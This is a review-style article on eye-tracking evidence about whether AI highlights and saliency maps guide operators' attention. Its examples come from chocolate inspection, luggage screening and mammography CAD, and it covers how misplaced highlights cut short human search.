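# Whether the regions an AI system highlights guide human operators' attention

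## What highlights are meant to do and how attention is measured

Many AI systems that help people inspect images mark part of the picture, for instance with a box around a shadow on a chest X-ray or a coloured patch over a mole. A highlight is any such mark, and the operator is the person who uses the system's output and remains responsible for the decision. Designers add highlights on the assumption that operators will look at the marked area and make better decisions as a result. Eye tracking lets researchers test directly whether operators look there.

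*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two laboratory experiments based on inspection in a chocolate factory. In the first, thirty people from a university's participant pool played the inspector. Each mould held 81 bars in three rows. In a trial where the AI system classified the mould as faulty, a line of text reported the verdict, and the participant then saw a photograph of the mould with a red box around a spot on one of the bars. The participant had five seconds to discard the mould or let it pass. Faults were hairs, scratches, air bubbles or similarly small defects, about a sixtieth of the mould's width. The researchers simulated the AI system, setting its verdicts and boxes themselves, which let them decide when the box would be wrong.

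For the box to guide the inspector as intended, four things have to happen, and each can fail separately:

- The inspector looks at the box.
- The look comes early, since a box that the eye reaches last saves no search.
- The inspector checks whether the boxed bar really is faulty.
- The inspector still searches the other bars when the box has not settled the matter.

How much an operator must search beyond a highlighted region depends on the job. One fault is enough to discard a mould, so an inspector may stop searching after one correct box, but a radiologist who confirms one marked nodule must still read the rest of the lungs. An operator who looks promptly at the mark may still accept the automated suggestion without looking for evidence against it (automation bias), or concentrate on the marked area and neglect the rest of the scene (attentional tunnelling). Psychologists had documented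 attentional tunnelling with simpler visual cues well before AI explanations existed.

### Detection marks and saliency maps

A detection mark is a box, circle or symbol at the place where a system has registered a target. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, says in guidance from 2022 that detection software for radiology is intended to "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. Software that also estimates the likelihood of disease belongs to a different class. Since directing attention is the declared purpose of detection software, it is fair to test whether the software does this.

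Whether marks can guide attention also depends on when they appear. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, studied boxes on chest X-rays in concurrent reading, where the radiologist sees the marks from the start. In second reading, the marks appear only after a first unaided look, so they cannot guide the first search.

A saliency map is a picture, often a heatmap, that shows an estimate of how much each image area influenced a model's output. A detection mark instead shows where the model located something. A classifier that outputs only "faulty" or "okay" reports no location, so a separate algorithm has to estimate afterwards which areas influenced its output. Operators may not be able to tell a saliency map from a detection mark, because software can easily draw a box around the hottest part of a heatmap. The red box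 in the chocolate task represented this kind of explanation, although it looked exactly like a detection mark.

### How a correct verdict gets a wrong highlight

The best-known way to make such a heatmap comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It applies to convolutional neural networks, image classifiers that slide many small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and asks, for every cell, how much the score for the chosen class would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. That rate of change is the gradient. The method then averages the gradients over all Z cells of a map, which gives the map a single weight:

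αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

Here y is the class score and Aₖ(i,j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i,j). The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖ · Aₖ)

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, this grid had 14 by 14 cells. Software then enlarges and smooths the grid to fit the image. On the chocolate mould, one cell would be about two bars wide, several times the width of the fault.

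Grad-CAM's averaging is a much bigger problem than its coarseness. Suppose one feature map responds to crack-like edges and has the value 5 in every cell, but the later layers of the network use only its top half, so the gradient is 0.2 in each upper cell and 0 in each lower one. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by the average gradient, 0.1, and gets 0.5 everywhere. It therefore highlights the bottom half as strongly as the top, although nothing in the bottom half affected the score.

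Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, produced this failure in a trained network. They cut the connections that let the bottom 24% of the picture influence the output. The network still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87% of the validation images. They then gave it 200 pictures with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. By their measure, about 22% of the strength of the Grad-CAM heatmaps lay in the blind strip. A variant called HiResCAM, which multiplies gradient and feature map cell by cell instead of averaging first, highlighted nothing there, but it blanked 61% of the picture, more than the 24% that was blind. Because the researchers built the blind strip on purpose, the experiment shows that the error can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary networks.

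The original Grad-CAM paper gives some idea of how often a heatmap fails to match the object. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest warm patch of each heatmap and scored the boxes on a standard collection of photographs. The network's first guess was wrong for 30% of the images, and either the label or the box was wrong for 57%. So for roughly a quarter of the images, the label was correct but the box did not fit the object, although some of those boxes were presumably just too large or too small.

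A highlight can also fall on something irrelevant when the heatmap is accurate, because the network has reached the right answer from the wrong part of the picture. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, mention heatmaps for skin-disease classifiers that highlighted fingers or lips, and networks that reported sheep on empty green hills. An operator cannot tell from the screen whether the heatmap is inaccurate or the network used the wrong part of the picture, since in both cases the verdict is right and the highlight is on something irrelevant.

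### Five outcomes

Crossing the verdict with the position of the highlight gives five cases. In the first chocolate experiment each block of 90 trials contained all of them:

| Outcome | Fault in the mould? | AI verdict | Highlight | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Yes | Faulty | On the fault | 42 |
| Correct rejection | No | Okay | None | 21 |
| AI miss | Yes | Okay | None | 9 |
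| AI false alarm | No | Faulty | On an intact bar | 9 |
| Misplaced highlight | Yes | Faulty | On an intact bar, fault elsewhere | 9 |

A misplaced highlight is hard to classify because the type of error depends on the system. A classifier with a saliency map has produced a correct verdict with a wrong explanation, while a detector that reports locations has produced both a false alarm and a miss in the same image.

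Checking the box and searching the rest are separate duties. A box appeared in 60 trials and was right in 42. In the other 18, the boxed bar was intact, but in 9 of those a fault lay somewhere else. An inspector who stopped after finding the boxed bar intact would therefore miss a fault half the time, yet might still feel diligent for having caught the AI system's error.

Two-thirds of these moulds were faulty, far more than a real production line would tolerate. People search differently when targets are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. Error rates from the laboratory may therefore not carry over to the factory, even where the comparison between highlight and no highlight does.

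### What an eye tracker records

Speed and accuracy alone cannot show which of the four steps failed. If a misplaced box makes inspectors faster, they may have trusted it without looking, looked at it and skipped the rest, or dismissed it quickly and used the time saved to find the real fault. Asking them afterwards where they looked is little help. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. They were no better at this than at guessing where somebody else would have looked.

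An eye tracker shines invisible infrared light at the eye and films its reflection from the cornea. The position of that reflection relative to the centre of the pupil shows where the person is looking. The eye moves in jumps called saccades, during which it takes in no visual information. Between saccades it rests briefly on one spot, and this pause is called a fixation. Software assigns each fixation to an area of interest, a zone the researchers have drawn around something that matters. In the chocolate task these zones were the fault, the highlight and the rest of the mould. The zone around the fault was much larger than the fault itself, which is sensible because the fault spans only 0.4 degrees of visual angle and the tracker can be off by up to half a degree.

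Most of the studies use a few measures calculated from these fixations. Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends inside an area. Time to first fixation is the time from the start of viewing until the gaze first enters the area, so it is the natural measure of whether a highlight draws the eye early. It needs to be compared with unaided viewing, because experts look at abnormalities quickly even without highlights. In the mammography and CT studies that van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues (2016) reviewed in *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, experts tended to reach an abnormality within half a second to two seconds.

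It is harder to measure whether operators check the AI output against the image. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) counted how often the gaze switched between the AI output and the X-ray, and measured how long it stayed on the X-ray. This worked because the AI output and the X-ray were in separate panels. When a box is drawn directly on the image, a fixation on the box is also a fixation on the evidence, so researchers have to infer checking from what operators do when the box is wrong.

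Large areas attract more gaze than small ones simply by being large. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, corrected for this with a ratio:

gaze ratio = (share of gaze time on the area) ÷ (share of the view that the area fills)

Random looking would produce a ratio of 1. In the simulated intensive care room, the ratio was 12.5 for the vital signs monitor, 6.5 for the AI screen and 1.3 for the patient mannequin.

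The ratio measures how strongly the red box draws the eye, but not how thoroughly an inspector searches. Suppose the zone around the box fills about 1.4% of the mould. One inspector views the mould for 2 seconds and spends 0.28 seconds in the zone, which is 14% of the time, so the ratio is about 10. A colleague views it for 4 seconds and spends 0.56 seconds in the zone. The ratio is again about 10, but the colleague spends 3.44 seconds looking at the other bars instead of 1.72. The ratio is also based on the assumption that every part of the picture is equally likely to draw the eye, which is untrue because people tend to look at the centre whatever is there.

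Search coverage, the share of the relevant image area that the gaze has passed over, comes closer to the fourth step, but it is hard to decide how much a single fixation covers. Sharp vision is narrow, and the useful region around it varies with the target and the background. Wu and Wolfe report one estimate for lung nodules of 3.5 degrees around the point of gaze, and another study in which detection had dropped by half at 5 degrees. Going from 3.5 to 5 degrees doubles the area that each fixation counts for. On an image the size of the chocolate mould, one fixation would then cover a third of the picture instead of a sixth. Wu and Wolfe therefore trust relative statements more, such as that people covered less of the image with highlights than without.

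Lower coverage isn't always worse, because experts learn which places can't contain a target. In one CT study, radiologists searched on average 26% of the lung tissue, and that portion contained 75% of the nodules. A fall in coverage is worrying when the missed targets were in the neglected areas.

### Looking, seeing and deciding

Gaze is an indirect and sometimes poor measure of attention. In one experiment, 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report the gorilla, although 12 of them had looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Experience seems to make little difference. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies and found that 62% of novices and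 56% of experts missed something unexpected, a difference that could be due to chance.

Attention can shift faster than the eyes, and it can shift without any eye movement. Radiologists who saw each chest X-ray for a fifth of a second, too briefly to move their eyes, still classified about 70% of the images correctly. An inspector may therefore notice a fault even if the eye tracker records no fixation on it.

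Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who began tracking radiologists' eyes in the 1970s, used gaze to sort missed lung nodules into three kinds of error. Brunyé and colleagues give the cut-offs. In a search error, the gaze never comes within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. In a recognition error, it comes that close, but for less than 600 milliseconds. In a decision error, it stays longer, but the reader still does not report the nodule. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

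A correct highlight can repair a search error because it brings the eye to the right place. It helps less when a reader has already studied the spot and judged it harmless, though it may give them a reason to reconsider. The share of misses that pointing alone could address varies by task. By the old proportions, it would be under a third. However, *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that search errors were almost non-existent in virtual fly-throughs of the colon, and that decision errors were relatively few in lung screening with CT.

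The 600-millisecond cutoff is also rather arbitrary because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* notes. The distinction between never looking at an abnormality and looking without reporting it is more reliable than the distinction between the two kinds of looking. There is little doubt about how to classify misses with long dwell times. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* gives an average dwell time of 3.1 seconds for lung nodules that readers fixated and still missed.

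### When a heatmap resembles an expert's gaze

Some researchers compare saliency maps directly with experts' gaze. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays with records of where five radiologists had looked. On one measure, the maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another. This agreement alone does not show that such a map would guide attention well.

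The conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison shows only that two pictures resemble each other, and it doesn't require any radiologist to have seen a map. If anything, a map that reproduces where experts already look adds the least for them, since a highlight is useful where they would not otherwise have looked.

Gaze records and heatmaps also show different things. A gaze record shows a search, including sensible guesses that turned up nothing, whereas a heatmap shows which areas contributed to the final output. An area that a radiologist never fixated may have gone unexamined, but the network processes the whole image, so a dark area on its heatmap means only that the area contributed little to the result. How closely the two match also depends on how researchers measure human attention. For photographs of single objects, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues found that Grad-CAM agreed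 best with areas people had selected by hand, and less well with their eye movements.

A poor match between a saliency map and the areas people choose is just as hard to interpret. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, list three explanations: the network may rely on unsuitable areas, the saliency method may wrongly identify the areas the network relied on, or people may be wrong about what matters. Similarity to human choices also does not reliably predict whether a map helps people, as Müller (2024) notes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies.

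To test whether a highlight guides attention, researchers must show the same image with and without it and record how gaze changes. The chocolate task included this comparison. Each trial with a box had a matching trial, shown to other participants, with the same verdict and the same fault but no box. In the matching trials, Müller and colleagues still logged every look at the spot where the box would have been.

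## Visual cues before explainable AI: target search, luggage screening and early mammography software

Psychologists studied how a box drawn on an image affects a person searching it long before such boxes were used to explain classifiers. They call the box a cue. In about thirty years of experiments with soldiers, students, baggage screeners and mammogram readers, correctly placed cues mostly helped people find targets. When a cue was in the wrong place, or didn't appear when it should have, people often did worse than when they searched without a cueing system.

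### Military target search

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, had sixteen people search for tanks, soldiers and land mines hidden in a landscape projected around them. For half of the targets, an arrow showed where to look, and a lock-on frame replaced it once the target came into view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, which participants had been told to prioritize over everything else. The arrows helped people find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device.

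This is attentional tunnelling, and it happened even though the arrow was correct. It was somewhat weaker when the frame lay over the target than when it stayed in the centre of the display. A misplaced highlight adds a system error, but even a correct mark on one nodule could in principle lead a reader to overlook a second nodule that the software did not mark.

Later experiments varied how often the cue was right. In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and look for camouflaged targets, with cues that were correct either always or 75% of the time. A closely related experiment, *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, used the same two levels of reliability. When the cues were only partly reliable, people more often detected an unexpected target that appeared together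 with a cued object. This suggests that people who had seen cues fail kept more attention on the rest of the terrain, though detections alone can't confirm it.

Maltz and Shinar (2003) studied the same trade-off with targets camouflaged in natural terrain. According to Müller and colleagues' summary, people relied more on reliable cues, so they made more wrong decisions on the occasions when those cues were wrong. Harder tasks increased both the benefit and the harm from the cues.

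### Luggage screening: where or whether

A direct cue shows where the suspected target is, while an indirect cue indicates only whether the system has found one. In the chocolate task, the red box was a direct cue and the line of text was an indirect one.

*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared direct and indirect cues in a luggage task. The direct cue was a green circle around the suspicious item and the indirect cue was a green border around the whole image, each at two levels of reliability. People used the circle more sensibly than the border. Their performance improved when the circle was more reliable, but the border's reliability made little difference. One likely reason is that people who know only that something is there still have to search the whole bag, which protects them from a wrong cue but means a correct one saves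 them little work.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, tested 140 people on X-ray images of cabin luggage. Twenty worked unaided, and the others had direct cues, indirect cues or a choice between them. Direct cues gave a clear advantage in detection and speed, but letting people choose their cues brought no benefit.

How much a cue helps depends on how well people do without it. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave 122 airport screeners simulated software that detects explosives. The software added little where the screeners already did well, but good software helped a lot where they did worse.

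Whether the screeners went along with an alarm depended on its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct:

positive predictive value = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

The share of alarms that are correct can be low even when the software is decent, because targets are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bags contain explosives, and the software flags 90% of those bags and 20% of the harmless ones. It then raises 18 correct alarms and 196 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. In the experiment, the false alarm rate was also 20% in the worst condition, but there were more targets, so about 30% of the alarms were correct. Even so, the screeners rejected about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

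Misplaced highlights can make people miss targets. In another luggage experiment, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) had students look for knives in greyscale X-ray images. Direct cues helped the students, but they missed most of the knives when the cue was on the wrong item. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) report that result in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* and then test professionals under more realistic conditions.

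The analysis covered 99 airport screeners, each of whom judged 534 colour images of bags. The simulated software looked only for explosives. It put a red frame on 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 wrong frames. For one group, all the wrong frames were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags with a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image, and a third group had half of each. The researchers had warned all the screeners that both kinds of error were possible.

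Screeners who saw misplaced frames missed about 8 percentage points more knives than screeners whose wrong frames were all on harmless bags. The effect on guns was smaller and less consistent. Guns are larger than knives and vary less in shape, so this fits the idea that wrong cues do more harm when the target is hard to spot. The software was never meant to detect knives, so a wrong cue for one kind of target can make people miss another kind.

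The 8-point drop probably understates the effect of misplaced frames, because only 16 of the 32 knife images in that group had one. If the whole loss fell on those 16 images, detection there dropped by about 16 points. However, the mixed group did no better, even though it had misplaced frames on only 8 knife images. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners whose wrong frames were always misplaced could learn to keep looking whenever they rejected one, while the mixed group had no such rule to learn. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

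### Early mammography software

The most detailed evidence on professionals working with a real system comes from breast screening. Software for computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas on a mammogram that may show cancer, and the people who read the images decide whether to recall the patient for further tests. In a British trial, 50 readers judged the mammograms of 180 women with and without marks from a CAD system called ImageChecker, and on average the marks made no detectable difference.

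The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software had failed to mark, too few to show how readers respond to such errors. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's marks. They did so badly that the researchers suspected the cases were too hard and asked 19 other readers to judge them without marks. The table gives the share of decisions in which readers correctly recalled the patient.

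| Cancers | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No marks at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

The comparison wasn't randomised, because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with marks also recalled fewer patients in every category, including healthy ones, so some of the gap may reflect a general reluctance to recall. But the gap was much larger for unmarked cancers than for correctly marked ones, and the gap for correctly marked cancers could be due to chance. Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but after the researchers removed six of these, the readers with marks still recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for the readers without marks.

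Attentional tunnelling can't explain the largest loss in the table, which occurred on images with no marks to hold the readers' attention. The readers seem to have treated the absence of marks as a sign of health, as their experience in the earlier trial had taught them to do. All of them had taken part in that trial, where each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers alongside 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Some readers seem not to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five thought the marks had become more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

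Alberdi's team could not tell how the absence of marks led to misses. Readers may have searched the unmarked films less thoroughly and never seen the cancer. Or they may have noticed something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. In the second case they were using the software to judge abnormalities, although its makers intended it only to help find them.

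#### Opposite effects behind an average of zero

The original trial's result suggested that readers had ignored the software's marks. To check this, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) re-examined 2,889 paper reports on which the readers had drawn the areas they found suspicious. In the 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had missed, an expert identified 82 separate areas of cancer, of which the software had correctly marked 48.

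With the software, readers picked out those 48 areas 1.6 percentage points more often than without it. They picked out the other 34 areas 4.7 points less often. Averaged over all the areas, the change is:

(48 × 1.6 − 34 × 4.7) ÷ 82 ≈ −1.0 point

This overall effect is too small to distinguish from chance, but it combines two real effects in opposite directions. False marks changed behaviour even more. When a healthy area was marked, readers noted it about 12 points more often and judged it suspicious about 5 points more often.

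The reports also show that a correct recall doesn't always mean the reader found the cancer. About 13.5% of the recalls in these cases were based on some other part of the image. There were 196 such recalls with the software and 196 without it, so the marks did not cause them. But any study that counts only recalls will count these as cancers the reader found.

#### Which readers the marks helped and hurt

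Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used the same trial to examine which readers the marks helped. They scored each reader's unaided ability as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy cases recalled, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of unaided readers who missed it. The software raised the detection rate by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less able readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most able readers on the 15 harder cancers.

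The second figure amounts to only about 13 decisions out of about 90 readings. The researchers also chose the dividing lines after looking at the results. And because they had picked the six readers for high scores without the software, we would expect somewhat lower scores with it by chance alone. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this effect was small. The 2008 analysis supports them. It avoided most of the problem by measuring ability both with and without the software, and it still found signs of harm among the best readers.

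Difficulty was also confounded with the accuracy of the marks. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so it tended to fail on the cases where readers most needed help.

### Why reliable cues make rare errors expensive

Simple arithmetic shows how the benefits and costs fit together. Let u be the chance that an operator finds a target without a cue, c the chance with a correct cue, and w the chance when the cue is wrong or missing. If the cue is right in a share r of cases, then:

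average gain = r × (c − u) − (1 − r) × (u − w)

Suppose an operator finds 60% of targets unaided, 90% with a correct cue and 40% with a wrong one. A cue that is right 75% of the time then raises detection by 17.5 points on average. Now suppose the system improves to 95% accuracy and the operator responds by searching less, so that detection after a wrong cue falls to 20%. The average gain rises to 26.5 points, but each wrong cue now lowers detection by 40 points instead of 20. Relying more on the better system is reasonable, but an evaluation that reports only the average would hide the greater harm from its rare errors.

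Difficulty has a similar effect. When u is low, a correct cue can help more, which fits the large gains Hügli and colleagues found where unaided performance was lower. Hard targets also require a more thorough search, so an operator who stops searching early is more likely to miss them. That would explain why misplaced frames reduced detection of knives more than of guns.

This pattern has a limit, though, because a wrong cue can only cause people to miss targets they would otherwise have found, so the loss can't exceed u. The most vulnerable targets should therefore be those that a careful search usually finds and a hasty one misses.

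The same limit may help to explain why the best mammogram readers' recall of hard cancers fell most with the software. Without it, they recalled 40% of those cancers, against 29% for the other readers, so their rate had further to fall. The claim that wrong cues hurt weak observers most is therefore doubtful, at least in mammography. There is better evidence that errors do more harm when a system is more reliable, but it comes largely from small military experiments, and the analysis of the trial data compared readers and cases, not systems of different reliability.

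### What recorded answers can't show

Most of these studies recorded what people answered and how long they took, so their claims that people ignored a cue or failed to search are inferences. The screeners who "ignored" correct alarms in the cry-wolf experiment, for example, may have examined every flagged area carefully and reached the wrong conclusion.

Response times don't show whether the frames guided screeners' attention either. Huegli and colleagues suggest that misplaced frames in their 2025 luggage experiment may have led screeners to stop searching early, but screeners who saw misplaced frames were no faster than the others. This could mean that they searched just as thoroughly, or that they spent time on the frame instead of the rest of the bag. The researchers name eye tracking as a way to find out.

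Researchers could use gaze records to sort the missed targets into the search, recognition and decision errors that Kundel and Nodine distinguished. An operator who notices a target but is reassured because the system did not mark it makes a decision error. The operator's gaze stays on the target or returns to it, but the operator does not report it.

Some gaze evidence predates the chocolate experiments. In Goh's luggage study, people with the green circle spent more time inspecting the target than people with the green border. They also did better once the aid was removed, perhaps because the circle had given them more practice at recognising the target. A direct cue can therefore draw people's gaze to the right object and keep it there, but the study gives little evidence of how thoroughly they search elsewhere.

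In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training as they looked for a target hidden in visual noise. Some of them had simulated software that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, where the marks mainly helped people locate the target, overall performance improved, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they did without the software and looked at less of the image.

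In the second experiment, the marks mainly helped people identify what they were looking at. People again searched less of the image, but they did not miss significantly more unmarked targets. The marks brought no benefit either. The reduced coverage is therefore evidence that marks change how people search, but searching less doesn't always make people miss more targets. The participants were novices searching artificial images, and professionals may have habits that protect them.

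If wrong cues harm performance by ending the search early, a misplaced highlight should reduce both the time operators spend on the rest of the image and their chance of looking at the target. This effect should grow with the system's reliability. If operators instead see the target but dismiss it, they should look at it about as often as they would without the highlight, and only their answers should change. An early end to the search is the more likely explanation for chocolate bars, where a fault is fairly easy to recognise once spotted. Dismissal is more likely for mammograms, where even experts who look straight at a cancer may disagree about what it is.

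## Factory inspection: chocolate moulds and textile fibres

In a simulated chocolate factory, Müller and colleagues found that people shown a misplaced highlight spent less time on the rest of the mould and looked at the fault less often, both signs of a search that ended early. Both effects were about twice as large when all the faults were hard to see.

### Two versions of the chocolate task

Each participant worked through two blocks of trials. In both, the line of text with the AI verdict appeared for 1.5 seconds before the mould, but only one block had the red boxes. Half the participants did the block with boxes first. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI system was or suggest a strategy.

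The comparison is therefore between a verdict with a box and a verdict alone. In the first experiment, participants also inspected some moulds without AI support and made about as many errors as with the verdict alone, so any benefit from the system came from the boxes.

The faults in the first experiment varied too much in difficulty. People made errors on only 4% of the air bubbles and nuts, but on 45% of the fractures. A fault that people notice immediately requires no search, so a wrong box can hardly interfere. For the second experiment, the researchers copied one evenly lit bar into all 81 positions and used only fractures. Thirty new people took part. The researchers had replaced four others because one fell asleep, one judged the AI system instead of the chocolate, and two could not see the faults. Each block had 150 trials instead of 90, with 70 correct detections, 35 correct rejections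 and 15 each of AI misses, AI false alarms and misplaced highlights.

The table gives average response times and error rates, first with the verdict alone and then with the boxes. In the block without boxes, a "misplaced highlight" trial shows a faulty mould with a correct verdict.

| Outcome | Time, first experiment | Errors, first experiment | Time, second experiment | Errors, second experiment |
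|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 1.6 → 1.1 s | 19.3 → 5.0% | 3.2 → 1.2 s | 32.7 → 1.9% |
| Misplaced highlight | 1.6 → 1.7 s | 17.2 → 27.4% | 3.1 → 2.9 s | 29.3 → 54.1% |
| AI miss | 1.6 → 1.5 s | 23.3 → 25.9% | 3.2 → 3.0 s | 43.1 → 50.9% |
| Correct rejection | 2.6 → 2.3 s | 1.9 → 1.1% | 3.7 → 3.5 s | 2.8 → 2.2% |
| AI false alarm | 2.9 → 2.4 s | 7.9 → 8.1% | 4.1 → 3.1 s | 9.5 → 6.7% |

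Across all trials, the boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. The AI's verdict was right in 80% of trials, so someone who always followed it would have had a 20% error rate. In the second experiment, people exceeded that rate when they had only the verdict, because they often overruled it when it was right, but they stayed below it when they also had the boxes.

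The boxes significantly increased errors only when they were misplaced. Misplaced boxes appeared in a tenth of the trials in the second experiment but caused about 43% of the errors that people made with boxes. Even so, if people kept behaving as they did here, more than half of the boxes on faulty moulds would have to be misplaced before the boxes caused more missed faults than they prevented.

### A trial with a misplaced highlight

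In a typical trial, based on average times from the second experiment, the participant reads in red letters that the chocolate is faulty, and then the mould appears. A red box surrounds a spot on one bar, but the fracture is on another bar some distance away. The participant looks at the box, sees smooth chocolate and notices that the highlight is wrong, as a designer would hope. The participant then looks over the other bars for about 1.6 seconds, enough for perhaps six fixations, and presses a key 2.9 seconds after the mould appeared. In just over half of these trials, the participant wrongly presses the key for "okay".

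Another participant gets the same verdict and mould without the box. This person spends 2.6 seconds on the bars outside the zones around the fault and the place where the box would have been. They answer after 3.1 seconds and are correct in about seven out of ten trials.

When people find nothing wrong inside the highlighted box, they rightly reject the highlight, but they also reject the verdict, which was correct. *How does correct and incorrect explainable artificial intelligence affect visual search?* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld) describes the same sequence, in which people often checked the highlight, found the area intact and then failed to search the rest of the image.

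Response times alone would not have shown this, because the misplaced box changed them by only 0.2 seconds, which could be chance. They changed so little partly because people spent time looking at the box. Response time minus the time spent on the rest of the mould was 1.3 seconds with the box and 0.5 without it, and people presumably spent most of the extra 0.8 seconds on the box.

Without a box, people usually stopped searching because they had found the fault, but with a misplaced box they often stopped because they had given up. When the AI raised a false alarm, there was no fault to find, and the box made people give up sooner. They answered after 4.1 seconds without a box and 3.1 seconds with one, and the time they spent on the rest of the mould fell from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds.

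### Never looking at the fault, or looking and dismissing it

The researchers wanted to know whether people who passed a faulty mould had ever looked at the fault, so they counted the trials in which at least one fixation landed in the zone around it. Again, the first figure is for the verdict alone and the second is for the block with boxes.

| Outcome | Looked at the fault, first experiment | Looked at the fault, second experiment |
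|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 85.6 → 98.4% | 73.5 → 93.9% |
| Misplaced highlight | 85.8 → 75.5% | 74.9 → 53.6% |
| AI miss | 83.9 → 83.9% | 68.9 → 68.4% |

In the first experiment, misplaced highlights raised the error rate by 10.2 percentage points and lowered the share of trials in which people looked at the fault by 10.3 points. In the second, the error rate rose by 24.8 points and the share fell by 21.3 points. Nearly all the additional errors could therefore have come from people never looking at the fault. When people did look at a fault, they spent about as long on it as in the other conditions, so there is no sign that the box made them hesitate.

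These averages can't show what happened in each trial. People can also see a fault without fixating it. When the box was correct in the second experiment, people failed to fixate the fault in 6.1% of trials but gave the wrong answer in only 1.9%. In the roughly 4% of trials where they answered correctly without fixating the fault, they may have noticed it from the corner of the eye or simply accepted the verdict.

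The text affected people differently from the box. In the second experiment, people without boxes looked at the fault 6 points less often when the text wrongly read "okay" than when it correctly read "faulty", but their error rate was 13.8 points higher. So more than half of the gap in errors seems to come from how people decided rather than where they looked. Some may have seen a fault and let it pass because the text was reassuring, while others may have accepted a "faulty" verdict without finding the fault. The first experiment showed the same pattern, with gaps of 1.9 points in looking and 6.1 points in errors.

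The absence of a box had much less effect than the absence of marks seemed to have in mammography. People passed intact moulds slightly faster when the system could show boxes, which suggests that an unmarked image reassured them. But when the system missed a fault, they looked at the fault just as often as in the block without boxes. Their error rate did rise by 7.8 points in the second experiment, and thirty people are too few to rule out a real effect of that size. Still, a fracture in a chocolate bar is fairly unambiguous once someone has spotted it, so a missing mark is less likely to change their mind.

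A misplaced highlight also cancelled the benefit of a correct AI verdict. In the second experiment, people who were shown boxes passed 54.1% of the faulty moulds that the AI system had flagged but highlighted in the wrong place, and 50.9% of those it had missed.

### What the searches reveal about effort

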